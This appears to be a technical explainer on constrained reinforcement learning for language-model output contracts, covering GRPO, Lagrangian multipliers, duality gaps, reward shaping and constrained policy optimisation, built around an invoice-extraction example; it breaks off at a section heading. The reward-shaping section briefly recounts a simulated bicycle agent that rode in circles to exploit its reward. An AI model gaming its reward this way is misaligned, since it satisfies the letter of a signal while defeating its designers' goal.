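# Constrained reinforcement learning for output contracts: Lagrangian penalties and trade-off frontiers

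## What an output contract is, and how it becomes a constraint in training

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more other quantities under a limit. Much of the research concerns robots, which must finish a task without hitting things. The same mathematics applies to a large language model whose output goes to a computer program, because the program can use the text only if it is in a certain format. Engineers usually train for format by adding a term to the reward and picking its weight by hand. In constrained reinforcement learning, they instead set the limit, such as "at most 5% of outputs may be malformed", and an algorithm finds the weight.

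An output contract is a requirement that a model's output must meet, regardless of its other merits. A short piece of code can check whether the output meets the requirement without assessing the quality of the answer. For example, the contract may require the output to parse as valid JSON (JavaScript Object Notation, a common text format for structured data), to put the answer inside specified tags, or to stay under a maximum length.

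Take a company that wants its payment software to read incoming invoices. A language model goes through each document and writes a record with fixed fields, and a schema lists those fields and their types. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a system of this kind, whose extractor returns JSON that conforms to a declared schema for invoice fields and line items. A very small record might look like this:

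`{"invoice_number": "2741", "currency": "EUR", "total": 118.50}`

If the model writes 181.50 for the total, the record satisfies the contract but the company pays the wrong amount. A strict parser will reject the whole record over a stray comma before the closing brace, even if every fact in it is correct.

In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from long documents, trailing commas accounted for 30% of the failures to produce valid JSON, and empty replies for another 40%. Some records were also cut off when the model ran out of output tokens. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on formats that business software uses and on some deliberately odd variants. The best model, GPT-4.1, kept to the format 86.9% of the time, and several strong models scored below 60%. Those scores are no guide to current models, but the suspected cause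 is more lasting. Zhang and colleagues think that models see only a narrow range of formats in the later stages of training, which would make training the place to fix format errors.

Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, notes that an "output contract" with a language model is typically statistical. For example, at least 95% of outputs on a reference set must parse as the target schema. Dingler also describes two ways to enforce a contract. Software can block every invalid token while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding (see "Training models to follow a JSON schema"), or it can repair the text afterwards. Blocking guarantees the syntax but can degrade reasoning. Training acts earlier than either method, by changing how likely the model is to break the contract.

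### Text generation as a sequence of choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and collects a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and its action as the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The policy, the rule by which an agent picks actions, consists of the model's probabilities for the next token. A rollout is one complete sampled response, which here is the invoice record from its opening brace to its closing one.

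The reward often comes only at the end, as a single number for the whole response, such as 1 if the extracted content is right and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm has to use this one number to adjust the probabilities of perhaps several hundred tokens. To do this, it computes the advantage, which measures how much better an action or a rollout did than the policy's average. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Subtracting the average makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected direction.

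How to estimate that average is a practical question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for some years the dominant method, trains a second network to predict it, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper substitute called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of G responses, scores them all, and compares each one with the rest of its group:

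Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, std is the standard deviation within the group, and Âᵢ is the advantage, which is the same for every token of response i. Suppose the model writes four records for the same invoice and three have the right content. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct record gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward does not affect that update.

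The rest of the algorithm limits the size of each update. For each token, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to remove the benefit of moving the policy far in a single update. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and used a drift penalty coefficient of 0.04.

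Dividing by the standard deviation creates what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little. With two right and two wrong records, the advantages are +1 and −1, whereas a single failure alongside three successes gets −1.73. Some researchers therefore propose leaving out the division, but that reduces the weight of hard questions on which only a few attempts succeed, and those attempts may be the most worth learning from.

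### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to include an output contract in training is to use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. In text generation, the starting states are the prompts, and the moves between states are trivial because each one adds the chosen token to the text.

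A CMDP adds one or more costs C₁, …, C_m and a threshold dᵢ for each. A cost is a second signal, kept apart from the reward, that measures violation of a requirement. In the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take from Altman, each policy π has an expected total reward J_R(π) and an expected total of each cost, J_Cᵢ(π). A policy is feasible if

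J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_R(π). In general both totals discount later steps. For a response that receives its scores once, at the end, and without discounting, J_R is just the average reward per response and J_C the average cost.

Achiam and colleagues justify using constraints by arguing that, for many applications, it is easier to specify a reward and some constraints than to design the behaviour through the reward alone. In the invoice case, the people who run the payment software can probably say how many rejected records a day their staff can handle, but they are unlikely to know whether a record's format matters 0.2 or 0.6 times as much as its content.

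For a contract that an output either keeps or breaks, the natural cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then

E[C] = 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation) = P(violation),

so the threshold is simply the highest violation rate that the constraint permits. Dingler's contract, with at least 95% of outputs parsing, becomes d = 0.05. Roboticists use the same device. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, score a whole trajectory by whether the robot stayed in its safe region throughout, and an expectation over trajectories thereby becomes a limit on the probability of, for instance, a collision.

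The expected cost equals the violation rate only when the cost is 1 for an output that breaks the contract and 0 for one that keeps it. If the cost counts schema errors instead, a model that makes one error in every twentieth record has an expected cost of 0.05, and so does a model that makes three errors in every sixtieth record, although the first model produces three times as many invalid records. A limit on the average count still caps the violation rate, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) cites this inequality as a way to replace a limit on probability with a more conservative limit on an average. The replacement can be stricter than necessary. Under a limit of 0.05, the model with three errors per invalid record has no room for more errors,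 even though its violation rate is under 2%.

### The Lagrangian, and a price for violations

An algorithm such as GRPO maximises one number, and a CMDP has at least two. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (J_Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian takes the expected reward and subtracts each constraint's excess over its threshold, multiplied by a number λᵢ called the multiplier. The multiplier's unit is reward per unit of cost. If the content reward and the format cost are each 0 or 1, λ = 2 means that one broken record cancels out two correct ones. A record with the right content and a stray comma then scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 scored by a record that parses but has the wrong total. At λ = 0.1 the record with the stray comma scores 0.9, so training does little to discourage stray commas. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*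 describes the multipliers as "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one.

For any fixed λ, the terms λᵢdᵢ are the same for all policies, so maximising the Lagrangian is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward R − λC. Wachi and colleagues think limits on expected cost are popular partly because cost and reward have the same mathematical form, so they can be added together and existing algorithms can work on the sum.

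The thresholds matter again once λ can move. Imagine an opponent who, after seeing the policy, sets λ so as to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost is over its threshold, the opponent can raise λ without end and push L towards minus infinity. If the cost is within the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the expected reward. A policy that does best against this opponent is thus a solution of the original constrained problem. Primal-dual methods turn the idea into an algorithm by alternating between two steps. They improve the policy at the current price, and then they adjust the price by the measured violation:

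λ ← max(0, λ + η (ĉ − d)),

where ĉ is the violation rate in the latest batch of responses and η a small step size. With d = 0.05, η = 0.5 and a measured rate of 20%, the price goes up by 0.075. If the rate drops below 5%, the price comes down again. It can look as though a constraint is only a weighted reward with an automatic dial, and whether that is true depends on a duality result (see "When a weighted reward can replace a constraint").

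### Three meanings of "hard"

Engineers often call an output contract a hard constraint, in contrast to a soft preference such as a friendly tone. But "hard" has at least three meanings in the literature. The differences are easiest to see with a token budget, say 1,000 tokens, because length varies continuously.

A contract that limits length to 1,000 tokens can hold on average, meaning E[length] ≤ 1,000. A model can meet this limit even if half its responses are 1,500 tokens long, as long as the other half are 500. The contract can also hold with high probability, meaning P(length ≤ 1,000) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small permitted failure rate such as 5%. Or it can hold on every output, so that P(length ≤ 1,000) = 1.

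The standard CMDP limits average damage, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a small decision problem. At each step an agent may go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, after which it collects neither. If average damage may not exceed 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but by a short calculation, about a third of episodes end with more than 5 units and roughly one in seven with more than 10. When damage must stay within 5 in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so in this problem the looser limit adds variance without increasing average reward.

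When a contract's cost is either 0 or 1, the expected cost is the violation rate, so limiting the average cost also limits the probability of a violation. This is useful because limits on probability are otherwise hard to handle. According to Wachi and colleagues, most work does not tackle them directly and relies on approximations or extra assumptions. However, the limit does not guarantee that any single record meets the contract. With d = 0.05, a model can violate the contract on 50 of every 1,000 records and still satisfy the constraint.

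The constraint limits the average failure rate over all prompts, so it doesn't control which prompts fail, and failures tend to be concentrated in the difficult ones. In *ExtractBench*, GPT-5 produced valid JSON for every credit agreement but for only 0 to 14% of documents of the other kinds. If nine invoices in ten are short and never fail, and the tenth is long and fails half the time, the overall failure rate is 5%, but a supplier who sends only long invoices will see half of them fail.

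In theory, setting d = 0 turns the limit on the average into a limit on every output, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. In practice, the model computes its token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every malformed record keeps some chance of appearing unless the decoding software removes the offending tokens. A team also can't confirm a zero violation rate by sampling. If 1,000 sampled records contain no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 300 rejected records a month for a company with 100,000 monthly invoices.

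### Shaping that keeps the goal and penalties that change it

Adding terms to a reward to steer training is called reward shaping. It was common long before language models, and it has a record of going wrong. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent was trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

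Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The policy that is best with this addition is also best without it. The bicycle's bonus fails the test because riding away from the goal ought to cost as much as riding towards it earns. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any addition of another kind may change which policy is best, unless one knows more about the problem.

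The reason is easy to see without discounting. Over a whole episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the additions sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The policy can't influence the first state, which is the prompt, but it can influence the last. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that the last state's potential can therefore change which policy is best in tasks that end, such as writing a response. In one example, one final state has reward 100 and potential 10, and another has reward 0 and potential 1,000. Shaping makes the second look better for any discount factor above 10/99. Grześ's remedy is to set the final state's potential to zero.

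For invoices, a potential might count the required fields the model has filled in so far. The model would earn a point for each field as it writes, then lose all the points at the closing brace. These gains and losses may speed up learning, but they add up to the same total for every complete response to a given prompt, so they cannot make a record that parses earn more reward than one that does not.

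A weighted penalty can change which policy is best, because the term −λC depends on the finished text and is not a difference of potentials with a zero at the end. An output contract needs this change, since the content reward alone does not discourage a stray comma. The weight is therefore part of the goal, and a badly chosen λ trains the model toward the wrong goal rather than just wasting training time, as a badly chosen potential would.

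### Trade-offs and a running example

When two objectives conflict, there are usually several defensible outcomes and no single best one. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a model with 92% correct content and a 10% violation rate dominates a model with 90% correct content and the same violation rate. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable outcomes that no other attainable outcome dominates, so from any point on it, content can improve only if format gets worse, and vice versa. Choosing a threshold or a weight amounts to choosing a point on the frontier, and which points a weight can reach depends on the frontier's shape (see "Tracing the trade-off frontier with reward weights").

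In an invented example, the invoice model can learn either of two behaviours. Behaviour A gets the content right 95% of the time and breaks the format 20% of the time, perhaps because the model reasons freely about each invoice but formats the record carelessly. Behaviour B gets the content right 88% of the time and never breaks the format. The grader scores content whether or not the output parses, so a correct total followed by a stray comma still earns the full content reward.

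| | Expected reward J_R (content right) | Expected cost J_C (format broken) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour B | 0.88 | 0 |

Because content and parsing are scored separately, neither behaviour is better on both. If content counted only in records that parse, A could score at most 0.80, and B would earn the higher reward without any constraint. Under Dingler's limit of 5%, A exceeds the threshold by 15 percentage points and B has no violations. The open questions are how much of A's seven-point lead in content the model can keep while staying within the limit, and whether any penalty weight λ would lead it there.

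## When a weighted reward can replace a constraint

If the invoice model had to follow one behaviour on every invoice, the 5% limit would force it to use B, since A breaks the format on 20% of records. But the model can also follow A on some invoices and B on the rest. If it follows A with probability p, its violation rate is 0.20p, so p can be at most 0.25. At that point, the share of invoices with the right content is

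0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.8975.

The best policy within the limit therefore uses B 75% of the time and scores 89.75%. That is 1.75 points above B's score, or a quarter of A's seven-point lead over B.

The Lagrangian determines whether a penalty weight λ would lead training to this mixture. With a threshold of 0.05, A scores 0.95 − λ(0.20 − 0.05), and B scores 0.88 − λ(0 − 0.05).

| Multiplier λ | Score of A | Score of B | What training selects |
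|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.89 | A |
| 0.35 | 0.8975 | 0.8975 | a tie |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.905 | B |

No fixed multiplier singles out the right policy, the 25:75 mixture of A and B. Any multiplier below 0.35 selects A, and any multiplier above it selects B. At exactly 0.35, A and B score the same, and so does every mixture of them, because a mixture's score is an average of theirs. The reward then gives the 25:75 mixture no advantage over using A all the time, even though A breaks the format four times as often as the limit allows.

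The number 0.35 is still useful for deciding where to set the limit. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 7 points and violations by 20 points, so the company loses 0.35 points of accuracy for each point of violations removed. Conversely, relaxing the limit from 5% to 6% would let the model use A 30% of the time and score 90.1%, a gain of 0.35 points. Relaxing the limit would be worthwhile if a rejected record costs the company less than 0.35 times as much as a record with the wrong content.

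### Why the two optimal values agree

The best score at λ = 0.35 is 0.8975, which is also the best reward within the limit. This equality is an instance of a general theorem.

The dual function g(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies for a given λ. It is never less than the best constrained reward, P*, because a policy that respects the limits has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term never lowers its score. Each g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on P*, and the dual problem is to find the lowest such bound, D*. In the example, g(0.20) = 0.92 and g(0.50) = 0.905, and the minimum is g(0.35) = 0.8975.

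The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. Minimising g is comparatively easy because g has only one variable per constraint and is convex, as a maximum of straight lines in λ. For many optimisation problems, though, the gap is positive, so the lowest bound is higher than what any solution can achieve. Reinforcement learning looks like such a problem because the expected reward depends on products of the probabilities of successive actions, which makes it non-concave in the policy.

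Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is nevertheless zero if the reward and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. In the example, B is such a policy because it has no violations and the limit is 5%.

Their proof depends on how P(d), the highest expected reward under threshold d, changes with d. In the example, P(d) = 0.88 + 0.35d until d reaches 0.20, after which A is within the limit and P stays at 0.95. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result in convex analysis, the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and P is concave (its graph has no dents). The multiplier is the slope of a line that lies on or above the graph and touches it at the chosen threshold. If the threshold were inside a dent, no such line could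 touch the graph there, and the duality gap would be the smallest vertical distance at that threshold between the graph and a line that stays on or above it.

To show that P is concave, Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how much of its (discounted) time the policy spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

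The expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. It is linear in ρ, though not in the policy, and the same holds for every cost. Vivek Borkar showed in 1988 that the set of possible occupancy measures is convex, so the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy.

Suppose we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different thresholds. By linearity, the resulting policy has the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two thresholds. The best reward at the average threshold is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, so the best reward is concave in the threshold.

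*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that dividing ρ(s, a) by the state's total, ρ(s), recovers the policy with the averaged occupancy measure. In each state, this policy weights the original policies' action probabilities by how often each policy reaches that state, rather than taking a simple average. In a language model, if a half-written record looks like the work of behaviour A, the mixed policy mostly continues as A would, because the random choice between behaviours happens early on and the text so far reflects the result.

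### Neural networks and the error term

The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues call a family of networks ε-universal if, for every policy, some network in the family differs from it by at most ε in every state, where the difference is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Small errors might be expected to compound over a long episode, but the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The dual value for networks, D*_θ, then satisfies

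P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B₀ + ‖λ*‖₁B) · ε/(1 − γ).

B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and of the constrained quantities. ‖λ*‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. If B₀ and B are both 1, the multipliers sum to 2, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the error is at most 3, while the highest possible total reward is 100. The limit on the error grows with the multipliers, so the approximation is less reliable when meeting the constraints means giving up more reward.

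Paternain and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With one learning step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. A coarser representation of the grid gave a larger gap, and with a very coarse one the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

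They caution that networks for continuous actions are not universal, because they usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Language models avoid this limitation because they assign a probability to every token. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), a paper on training language models to write database queries with GRPO under constraints, similarly concludes that the gap depends mainly on how well the model's parameters can cover the space of policies, and that it is zero if the coverage is perfect. Neither result shows that training will find the best policy for a given multiplier. Paternain and colleagues assume that training comes within some δ of the best, and δ then appears in their convergence guarantee.

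### A problem that no fixed weighting solves

A zero gap means only that two numbers are equal. Maximising the weighted reward can still produce a policy that violates the constraint, as the tie at 0.35 shows. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls assuming otherwise the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, but a constrained problem may need a policy that randomises. If the randomised policy is optimal at the right multiplier, some deterministic policy must tie with it, and that deterministic policy may violate the constraint.

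Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings, so she can't work out what to play from Bob's strategy alone. But Bob could gain by changing his strategy unless Alice also plays each move a third of the time. Likewise, the right policy is the one for which no change of multiplier would lower the Lagrangian.

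*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner example. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. One solution is to choose each move by tossing a fair coin, which leads to a third of the time in each place.

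The weighted reward is 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R₁ forever, and the same goes for λ₂ and R₂. If both weights equal 1, every step gives the same reward, so all policies tie and the reward can't distinguish the solution from the others.

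The duality gap is still zero. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every policy earns 1 per step, and subtracting the two thresholds of 1/3 each leaves 1/3, which is the share of time that the best constrained policy spends in R₀. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that, in general, every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but a policy that maximises it need not solve the constrained problem. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, that policy is the solution and a fixed weight is enough.

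### Making the multiplier part of the state

A deterministic agent with some memory could also solve the monitoring problem, for instance by repeating the tour R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose using the multipliers as that memory. Training is ordinary reinforcement learning with a few extra inputs. The agent sees the current place and a randomly drawn set of multipliers, and it learns the best behaviour for each set.

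When the trained agent runs, the multipliers start at zero and keep changing. After each short stretch of steps, λ₁ rises if the agent spent less than a third of the time in R₁ and falls if it spent more, though never below zero. As long as λ₁ stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall. Once λ₁ exceeds both 1 and λ₂, the agent switches from leaving R₁ at once to staying there, and the shortfall shrinks. In the reported run of 1,000 stretches of ten steps, the policy kept switching between these two extremes. Neither is a solution, but the agent spent a third of its time in R₁ on average.

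Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the method satisfies the constraints with probability one in the long run, and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the multipliers and B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its threshold. The proof again requires that some policy satisfy every constraint by a margin. They also trained an agent to patrol four regions of a square, spending at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the respective regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

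A standard primal-dual method satisfies the constraints in the same averaged sense, but the policy has to relearn its behaviour whenever the multiplier crosses the critical value. In the three-place problem, relearning took roughly 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ passed 1. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment may therefore yield a policy at one of the extremes. Averaging all the policies from the run would solve this, but it requires storing every version of the network, which is impractical for large networks, and averaging the network parameters is not equivalent. The section "Self-adjusting multipliers in the Safety Gym experiments" covers how multiplier updates behave in practice.

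An invoice system could use the same idea. During training, the developers would include the current λ in the prompt. During serving, the software would raise λ after rejected records and lower it after valid ones. These updates would be simple because a parser detects violations immediately. The guarantee would still cover only the long-run average.

### How much the ties matter for language models

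The two-behaviour example exaggerates the problem because it treats all invoices as alike. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a finite problem with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With one limit on format violations, a model that can tell invoices apart therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. For each invoice, it can use A if the extra accuracy per violation exceeds λ, and B otherwise. As λ rises, the model switches from A to B on a few invoices at a time, so some fixed weight should bring the violation rate close to the limit.

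This also makes randomisation easier to accept. Szepesvári notes that a system that makes random decisions raises questions of accountability and reproducibility. But if we ban randomness, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The drift penalty in language model training, usually β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, can remove ties completely. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that the constrained problem with this penalty has no duality gap and reduces to an unconstrained one at the optimal multiplier. For a fixed λ, the best policy has an explicit form, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calls a Gibbs tilt of the reference model:

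π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r and c are the response's reward and cost. Each λ gives exactly one policy, so finding the right multiplier means searching over a single number. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about uniqueness for a related method that works during generation. The slope of the dual function at λ equals the permitted cost minus the expected cost of the tilted policy, so the search stops where the two costs are equal.

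In the invoice example, if the choice between A and B is a single action and the reference model picks them equally often, a fixed λ of about 0.405 produces the 25:75 mixture when β = 0.01. If λ is off by 0.01 in either direction, the violation rate is 4.3% or 5.8% instead of 5%. With β = 0.001, the correct λ is about 0.355, and the same error gives a rate of 0.9% or 14%. A weaker drift penalty makes the result much more sensitive to λ. The formula also describes an exact optimum over all probability distributions, which a trained network only approximates.

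### A threshold of zero

The theorem doesn't apply when the violation threshold is zero, which engineers may want if they think of a schema as a hard requirement. A violation rate can't be negative, so no policy can get strictly below this threshold, and Slater's condition fails. The error bound for neural networks is also uninformative here because it depends on the multipliers of a problem with tighter constraints. Paternain and colleagues point out that these multipliers are infinite when no policy can satisfy the tightened constraints.

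*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* writes a CMDP with finitely many states and actions as a linear program whose unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure. A linear program has zero duality gap and a finite optimal multiplier whenever a solution exists and the best value is finite, even if Slater's condition fails. Generating text from a finite vocabulary, with a maximum length and a finite number of prompts, is a finite problem of this kind.

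With a threshold of zero, the dual function in the invoice example is the larger of 0.95 − 0.20λ and 0.88. It reaches its minimum of 0.88 at λ = 0.35 and stays at that value for every larger λ. Any fixed weight above 0.35 selects B alone, so a weighted reward works better here than it did with a threshold of 5%.

Knowing how large to make the weight is difficult. Suppose the model could also learn a behaviour with 90% correct content and 1% violations. This behaviour has two points more accuracy than B and one point more violations, so only a weight above 2 would rule it out. Rarer violations that add a little accuracy can require much larger weights. If the model could trade the two off continuously, with accuracy 0.88 + 0.1√v at violation rate v, the violation rate that maximises the reward at weight λ would be 0.0025/λ². That is 0.25% at λ = 1 and 0.0025% at λ = 10, and no finite weight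 brings it to zero.

An automatic multiplier does not solve this, because with d = 0 the measured excess is never negative and the update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. Since the network always assigns some probability to malformed records, λ will keep growing. A small positive threshold is more practical in training, and constrained decoding can block the remaining syntax errors.

### When the environment is uncertain

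The proof of a zero gap also assumes that one fixed set of transition probabilities governs both the reward and the costs. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the gap can be positive when the probabilities lie in a known range and the policy must do well in the worst case.

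In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent earns the main reward in one state and must collect a minimum amount of a second reward in another. Its attempts to leave the first state fail with a probability between 25% and 75%. A low failure probability is the worst case for the main reward, since the agent leaves more often, and a high one is the worst case for the constraint. The worst-case values of the two rewards therefore no longer come from a single occupancy measure, and the averaging argument no longer holds. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1, their formulas give a best constrained reward of 1.727 but a dual value of 1.755. Their algorithm uses no multipliers and instead improves whichever constraint the policy currently violates.

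The result depends on the kind of policy allowed, and Ma and colleagues consider policies that see only the current state. An agent that tossed a weighted coin once at the start, and then either always or never tried to leave, would reach the dual value of 1.755. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Zhengfei Zhang and others proved in 2024 that the gap is zero for policies that make this kind of initial random choice, but they regard that as a different problem. A language model can base its whole response on an early random choice, so the gap matters less for text than for a robot controller that reacts only to its current position.

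### Whether one reward can express every goal

These results bear on an older dispute about Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for any problem with constraints on expected values, because combining the rewards into one will generally not be enough. He still considers single-reward methods useful as a component, with another procedure adjusting the weights.

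*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single reward, depending only on the agent's latest experience, can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic conditions for expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when an extra step precedes an outcome. Constraints can violate the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option.

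With the invoice model, the company prefers B to A under the 5% limit because A violates it. If each option instead handles 25% of the records and B handles the other 75%, the mixture with A has exactly 5% violations and 89.75% accuracy, while the other is still just B, with 88% accuracy. The company's preference reverses, because it now prefers the option that includes A.

One can take this as a failure of the hypothesis or as a reason to doubt the constraint. Bowling and colleagues neither simply confirm nor refute the hypothesis, and for output contracts the answer depends on how harm grows with the number of violations. If each rejected record takes a clerk three minutes, the harm is proportional to the number of rejections. A fixed penalty per violation then expresses the company's goal exactly, and the 5% limit is only a rough substitute for it. If the staff can repair 50 records a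 day and any more would delay payments, the harm jumps once rejections pass 50, and a fixed penalty misrepresents it.

Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if the ranking corresponds to a linear weighting of the individual rewards. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce the ranking that comes from maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the minimum.

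Skalse and Abate's result depends on defining a task as an ordering of all policies from worst to best. If a task only means making one particular policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. For the invoice model, a penalty of 0.40 correctly ranks B above A, but it also ranks B above the policy the company wants, the mixture with 5% violations.

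## Constrained policy optimisation on simulated robots

A robot that learns by trial and error can do damage long before it has finished learning. Achiam and colleagues give the example that an industrial arm learning to assemble a product might break itself, damage the plant around it or hurt someone nearby. A primal-dual method offers limited protection, because the multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, and the theoretical guarantee of a safe policy applies only at the end of training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to keep every policy within the limit throughout training.

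### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

To choose a safe update, the algorithm must estimate how much a new policy π′ will cost before anyone runs it. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 gives the exact answer:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with states s from π′ and actions a from π′.

The cost advantage, A_C(s, a), is the old policy's advantage computed for cost instead of reward. The formula averages over the states that the new policy would visit, but the available data come from the old policy, so CPO uses the old policy's states instead. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate, matches the value and slope of the true cost at the old policy, so it is accurate for small changes. It becomes less accurate as the policies diverge, because a robot that acts differently visits different states.

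Achiam and colleagues worked out how large the error can be. Let D(s) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. They proved that

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ surrogate change + 2γε / (1 − γ)² · (average of D over the old policy's states),

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. It appears twice because a small difference in behaviour can lead the robot astray for many steps, and the cost of being astray also adds up over many steps. Earlier bounds used the largest difference between the policies in any state, which is hard to measure. An average over visited states can be estimated from samples. A matching lower bound holds for the reward.

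### One update, step by step

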